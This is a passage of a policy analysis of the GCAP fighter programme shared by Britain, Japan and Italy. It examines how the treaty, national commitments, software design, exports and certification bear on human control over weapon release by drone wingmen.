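This seems to contradict Richard Berthon, the British defence ministry's director of future combat air, who told MPs in 2024 that the partners had already agreed on system requirements. Both accounts are probably true, since the partners could have agreed on long range, a large payload and better stealth without deciding how long a pilot has to stop a wingman from firing.

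### No public rule on human control

The three governments have not published a common rule on human control for GCAP. The treaty does not mention AI or the decision to fire. Article 61 requires the partners to implement the treaty in accordance with international law, including international humanitarian law, but that law already binds all three. The British announcement of the July contract mentions AI as one of the aircraft's technologies but does not discuss who authorises an attack. At Farnborough on 21 July, the three defence ministers welcomed the two contracts and discussed Canada's new role as an observer, but the Japanese Ministry of Defense's account of the meeting, *Japan-UK-Italy Trilateral Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2026), does not mention human control.

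The governments may have agreed on a classified rule. Requirements for a combat aircraft are usually secret, and knowing exactly when a wingman stops firing would help an enemy. But publishing a general principle, such as a promise that a person will authorise every attack on a crewed aircraft, would help an enemy very little, so secrecy does not fully explain why no such principle is public.

British officials have said more about human control of weapons in GCAP than their partners, mostly to Parliament. Berthon told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the contested environment in which the aircraft would fight "requires the use of humans in order to allow the use of kinetic force". This is the closest thing to an official statement about firing decisions in GCAP. It supports putting a pilot in the fighter, but Berthon presented the need for humans as a consequence of the environment,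 not as a permanent rule. He did not specify whether a person must approve each shot.

The minister for defence procurement put more emphasis on competition, telling a separate inquiry into military AI that British systems would always comply with international law but that Britain should be "wary of overly restraining our development efforts" because adversaries might ignore such norms. The two statements are compatible with anything from a human approving each shot to an aircraft attacking within preset limits after losing its communications link.

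The committee's January 2025 report recommended that the government prepare GCAP for advances in AI by Britain and its adversaries, and make it flexible enough to fly with a range of uncrewed aircraft. It made no recommendation on human control. The government replied in March that AI in the fighter would help the pilot by "tasking sensors, triaging data, and analysing high-intensity combat situations". It expected uncrewed aircraft to operate "with a high degree of autonomy". The tasks listed for the fighter appear to include finding and ranking targets, but not releasing weapons. The government did not list the tasks AI would perform in the uncrewed aircraft.

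The chief of the air staff told the committee that the fighter would enter service with a pilot but that an uncrewed version was "absolutely" possible in the longer term. Removing the pilot would change the shared aircraft more than any software setting would. The three governments would then have to decide what the fighter itself does when its communications link fails, a question they can now leave to their separate wingman projects.

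### National wingmen for a shared fighter

In April, Jennings (2026) reported in *Governments award Edgewing first GCAP contract* that each country would develop its own wingmen. A month later, Edgewing wrote that GCAP currently covers only the fighter and its systems, and that responsibility for the accompanying drones "hasn't currently been determined". The British government places uncrewed aircraft in its own, wider Future Combat Air System. National projects are therefore the working assumption, though the partners could still build or buy a wingman together.

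Britain's wingman effort, the Royal Air Force's Storm Fighter, is the furthest along. BAE Systems unveiled a demonstrator for it, the Brontanax, at Farnborough in July 2026. The demonstrator should fly in 2027, at first alongside the Typhoon, the fighter that GCAP will replace. Britain launched an earlier £30 million project, Mosquito, in 2021 to demonstrate an uncrewed fighter, but cancelled it less than 18 months later because smaller and cheaper aircraft looked like better value.

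Japan is paying for research on networks that link crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and it has asked companies for AI that could fly its wingmen. It does not seem to have named an aircraft for that role. Marrone finds that Italy lags in uncrewed combat aircraft and could use GCAP to catch up. Leonardo has a joint venture with the Turkish drone maker Baykar, which showed the Astore Levante drone at Farnborough. Neither Leonardo nor the Italian government appears to have presented the drone as a wingman for GCAP.

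If each country keeps developing its own uncrewed wingmen, most of the designs the partners disagree about will be outside the shared programme. Whether a wingman can attack after losing its link to the fighter depends mainly on the wingman's own software, because the fighter can no longer send it commands. Britain could therefore allow such attacks by its wingmen even if Japan ruled them out for its own. The fighter's own missiles cause fewer problems, since a pilot on board can approve each target.

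This separation has limits. A small air force may prefer to buy a partner's wingman, and Italy, which has the least existing work to build on, is the most likely to do so. The fighter also has to command the wingmen, so its software will handle at least one side of every exchange about an attack. A national commitment could still affect the shared aircraft through the requirements, a Japanese review, the software settings or the approval of exports and upgrades.

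### A common rule as strict as Japan's

The partners could set one requirement that even the strictest of them accepts. For instance, they could agree that a wingman's permission to fire must end when its link to the fighter fails. They would then have one design to test and one way to train pilots. Berthon told MPs that mismatched requirements tend to undermine international programmes, and three governments trying to deliver an aircraft by 2035 have good reason to avoid a long argument about autonomy.

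Japan could also find some support in Article 11 of the treaty, which requires the Agency to meet the partners' requirements while complying with "all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party". If Japan treated Requirement A-2 as one of these, the Agency would struggle to justify ordering shared software that violated it.

However, A-2 is a policy in a ministry guideline, and "regulatory requirements" more naturally refers to binding rules such as those on airworthiness. Freedom of action is also supposed to prevent a partner's policy from making Britain give up a kind of attack that it considers lawful and sometimes necessary. Since Article 12 allows requirements that only two countries want, Britain and Italy could order the function together without Japan.

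The strictest rule would also be hard to identify, because Japanese reviewers could read A-2 as either allowing or forbidding attacks after the control link is lost. British and Italian negotiators are unlikely to accept a permanent limit based on a Japanese position that the ministry may revise.

The partners would find it easier to agree on a minimum, such as requiring every GCAP fighter to be able to hold back a wingman's missiles until the pilot approves a target, send an abort order, and record both. This would give Japan what it needs for its strictest reading of A-2, and Britain would lose nothing. But it would guarantee only that the aircraft *can* keep a person in charge of each attack. An air force could still add a looser mode. There is no public evidence that the partners have adopted a minimum or a prohibition.

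### A Japanese review of shared work

Japan could also act alone. Its defence ministry cancels projects that fail its legal and policy review. Japan also pays for a large part of GCAP and, according to Marrone, allocated 112.7 billion yen (about $800 million) to it in the 2025 budget. The other partners could not easily replace the Japanese companies, since JAIEC owns a third of Edgewing and Mitsubishi Electric is helping to build the sensors and communications.

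Japan's promise covers developing weapons, so Japan could object to Japanese engineers writing a firing mode that only the Royal Air Force would switch on. It could do so when the partners decide whether to approve each phase of GCAP, as the treaty requires. A review before the next phase could reveal a problem while it was still cheap to fix.

The programme's new structure makes this harder. Until April 2026 the three governments paid for the work through separate national contracts, so Japan's ministry could treat the Japanese part as its own project. Jennings reported that when the Agency awarded Edgewing its first contract, the Agency's chief executive, Masami Oka, said the work would now form part of a single international programme. The Agency is now the customer. Many of its staff are officials on loan from the three governments, but Article 15 forbids those governments to influence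 how they do their jobs.

A failed review in Tokyo would therefore have no direct effect on an Edgewing contract. Japan would have to take its objection to the Steering Committee, withhold money or, in the extreme case, withdraw from the treaty. A threat to withdraw over one firing mode would not be very credible, because Japan needs the fighter to replace its F-2s. A British minister called the 2035 date "militarily crucial" and cited the threat to Japan in particular. Japanese reviewers would probably ask Edgewing for a change instead, or ask that Japanese staff and money be kept out of the part they objected to.

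The second request might be difficult to meet. Edgewing's owners want teams from all three countries to work together, to avoid the rigid division of labour that slowed the Typhoon. Keeping Japanese engineers away from one function would bring back some of that division. Because this would hurt Britain as well as Japan, Japan has some bargaining power even without a formal veto.

The review can influence a Japanese wingman much more than the shared fighter, because the ministry is the wingman's customer and can refuse to pay for it. The available evidence also suggests that the review is more relevant to wingmen, since the call for wingman AI cites the guideline and no review of the shared fighter appears to be public.

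### One aircraft with three sets of software

Separate national software would let each government keep its own rule without imposing it on the others. A speaker for the Defence Committee told Parliament that GCAP's open-system architecture allows software to be "plugged into and taken out of the hardware", according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). In evidence published by the UK Parliament, aviation journalist Tony Osborne told MPs that the design allows easier upgrades and more freedom to modify the aircraft than earlier fighters did.

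On this approach, a pilot in a British fighter could authorise a wingman to attack one type of aircraft in a marked area for ten minutes, even if the link failed. In a Japanese fighter, the same menu would let the pilot approve only individual targets. Neither government would have restricted the other. This is the best argument that the national commitments will hardly limit the shared design.

A common mode that each air force can leave off works better for Britain and Italy than for Japan. If Edgewing wrote the ten-minute mode into the common software, Japan would have helped to pay for it and develop it even if the Japanese air force left it off. The mode might also bring a Japanese formation within the GGE's characterisation of LAWS even when switched off, although a formation without the mode would probably fall outside it.

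Japan therefore has reason to prefer a separate module over a switch. Britain could pay for the module, have British engineers write it and load it only into British aircraft. Marrone reports that Edgewing's owners will develop the most valuable technologies inside the joint venture while partner companies develop others outside it, partly to preserve each country's freedom to modify the aircraft. A national weapons module would fit that arrangement.

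An air force under attack could also switch on a forbidden mode overnight, but would need weeks or months to obtain, install and test a missing module. To critics who doubt that governments will keep their promises in wartime, this difference matters more than the wording of any policy.

Freedom of modification is only useful to a country whose engineers can make the changes themselves. Marrone argues that Leonardo would need an unprecedented view of the technology throughout development. If Italy wanted tighter limits than Britain on how far a wingman may extend its search, but Leonardo did not understand the code that enforced them, Italy would have to ask Edgewing to make the change and would depend on the joint company's timetable and prices, much as it depends on the Americans for the F-35.

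Even with separate modules, national rules would affect the shared aircraft. If a single block of code ranked the targets, assigned a missile to each and permitted its release, Japan could not tighten the last step without rewriting the others. If Edgewing's engineers put the permission to fire in a separate block, each country could replace only that block. They would have to make this choice early, while the software is still easy to change. Japan's commitment could shape the structure of the software without removing any capability from a British aircraft.

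### Objections to an export or an upgrade

A partner can also object to exports after the design is complete, as Germany did with the Typhoon. In 2018 Britain signed a memorandum of intent to sell 48 of the aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Germany, a partner in the programme, blocked the sale over Saudi human rights abuses and lifted its veto only in early 2024. The House of Commons Defence Committee found that the veto had significantly harmed the British combat aircraft industry. A GCAP partner could similarly object to selling the fighter to a country that planned to let its wingmen attack without a pilot's approval.

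Britain, Italy and Japan wrote Article 50 of the treaty to deal with disputes over exports. Each government must support the others' exports as far as possible, and if one has concerns, all three must consult without delay. The article does not mention a veto, but a government whose law forbade a sale could still refuse to release its components, because the duty of support applies only "in accordance with legal obligations and regulations" and with due regard for national security. Japan is the most likely to refuse. In March 2024 it agreed to allow exports of the GCAP aircraft, but only to 15 countries that had signed defence equipment agreements with it.

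All three governments badly want exports, because each extra sale lowers the price of their own aircraft. Germany's objection to the Saudi sale concerned the buyer's conduct, and no partner seems to have ever blocked the sale of a combat aircraft because its software was too autonomous. If one did, the partners could usually settle the objection by selling the fighter with stricter software. The dispute would then determine what the foreign customer receives but have little effect on the aircraft that the three air forces fly.

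But a foreign buyer might not accept the stricter version. If salespeople at BAE Systems expected Japan to object to the looser one, they would have an incentive to ask for a fighter whose standard software all three governments could export. That expectation could influence the design years before Japan objected.

No article of the treaty lets a partner block an upgrade that another makes to its own aircraft. The Typhoon programme shows why the partners might want to keep it that way. Brian Phillipson, a former head of the company that managed the Typhoon, told the committee that all four nations had to ratify some decisions that were supposed to belong to industry. Officials used this to put pressure on the programme, often over unrelated issues, and the delays were expensive.

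Upgrades to the shared software are easier to obstruct. If Britain wanted Edgewing to add longer-lasting permissions to fire to the common version, it would presumably need the Steering Committee to set the requirement and approve the money. Japan could object there, and the outcome would depend on the committee's voting rule, which nobody outside the governments seems to know. Britain could avoid the dispute by paying for its own version, but it would also have to pay to maintain that version for decades.

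### What is hard to make national

If the three air forces want to fly together, their fighters and drone wingmen must use a common language. Aviation News' *UK, Japan, Italy Push Forward With Next-Generation GCAP Fighter Development* reports that the fighter should be able to coordinate several kinds of drone, carry weapons from all three partners, and be broadly compatible with NATO and US weapons. Engineers will have to define a set of messages for the fighter and its drones to exchange, such as "request approval for this target", "approved" and "abort".

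If the message set contained no message that meant "attack any aircraft of this type in this box until 14:20", no pilot in any of the three air forces could give that order from a GCAP cockpit. British planners could still allow a wingman to attack after losing its link by loading the same permission into its mission file before take-off. But the commander would then have to judge the whole attack in advance, which could easily be a worse form of control than letting the pilot set the limits when the situation was clearer.

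What a wingman does after it loses its link also partly concerns all three countries. Suppose an Italian pilot is leading a British wingman and a Japanese one when jamming cuts off both. The Japanese wingman makes its missiles safe, while the British one keeps hunting for targets in its assigned area for ten minutes. The Italian pilot needs to know how each will behave, at least to avoid flying into that area. The fighter's display must therefore accurately describe each wingman's rules, even those that the pilot's own government would not allow.

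A simpler option would be for the partners to agree that any wingman under another country's command makes its missiles safe when the link fails, and to let each air force choose its own rule when it flies alone. A British formation could then use preset limits, and an Italian or Japanese pilot would not have to launch an attack under British rules.

All three governments want records that let them trace an attack to a responsible person. Investigators would need to know what the pilot saw, how long it was on the screen, which button the pilot pressed and when the wingman fired. Some of this information comes from the fighter and some from the wingman, so both aircraft must keep compatible records with synchronised clocks. If Edgewing does not design the shared cockpit to record how long a proposed target was on display, Japan cannot recover that information after an accident, however strict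 its own record-keeping rules are.

Investigators might also need to know how and why the software was designed as it was. Article 28 of the treaty makes GIGO's archives inviolable, which normally means that no court or police force may search them. National auditors may examine the Agency's documents, but their job is to check on public administration and report to their parliaments. A Japanese investigator might have to rely on the Agency's cooperation to find out who set the confidence level at which the software labels an aircraft hostile.

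Under Article 54, GIGO bears the international liability for its activities and no partner government does. This does not excuse an air force that carries out an unlawful attack. But if a mistake in a requirement GIGO wrote caused the attack, responsibility could rest with an organisation that belongs to all three governments and has no commander. Japan puts weight on accountability, so it has a particular interest in making the Agency record who approved each requirement.

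Certification is probably the hardest thing to divide. Edgewing is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness and certification, and the Agency coordinates this work in support of each country's own regulations. Designers usually separate flight software from mission software so that changing one does not require fully retesting the other. National weapons modules would benefit from this separation, but someone still has to show that each module works safely with the shared code.

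Each national on/off setting in the weapons software would double the number of possible combinations, so six settings would produce 64. Engineers might certify only the three that the air forces had chosen. If a government then changed one setting during a war, its aircraft would be flying with a combination that nobody had tested, and a fault might release a missile even though the pilot had refused approval.

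The code that recognises targets raises a similar problem, even if the partners never change the settings. The three air forces would probably share most of it, since none of them benefits from recognising enemy fighters less well. An error would then mislead pilots in all three, whatever their governments require before they fire. Each correction would also have to pass three sets of national checks. If Britain accepted an update in March and Japan in September, their fighters might identify the same aircraft differently for six months.
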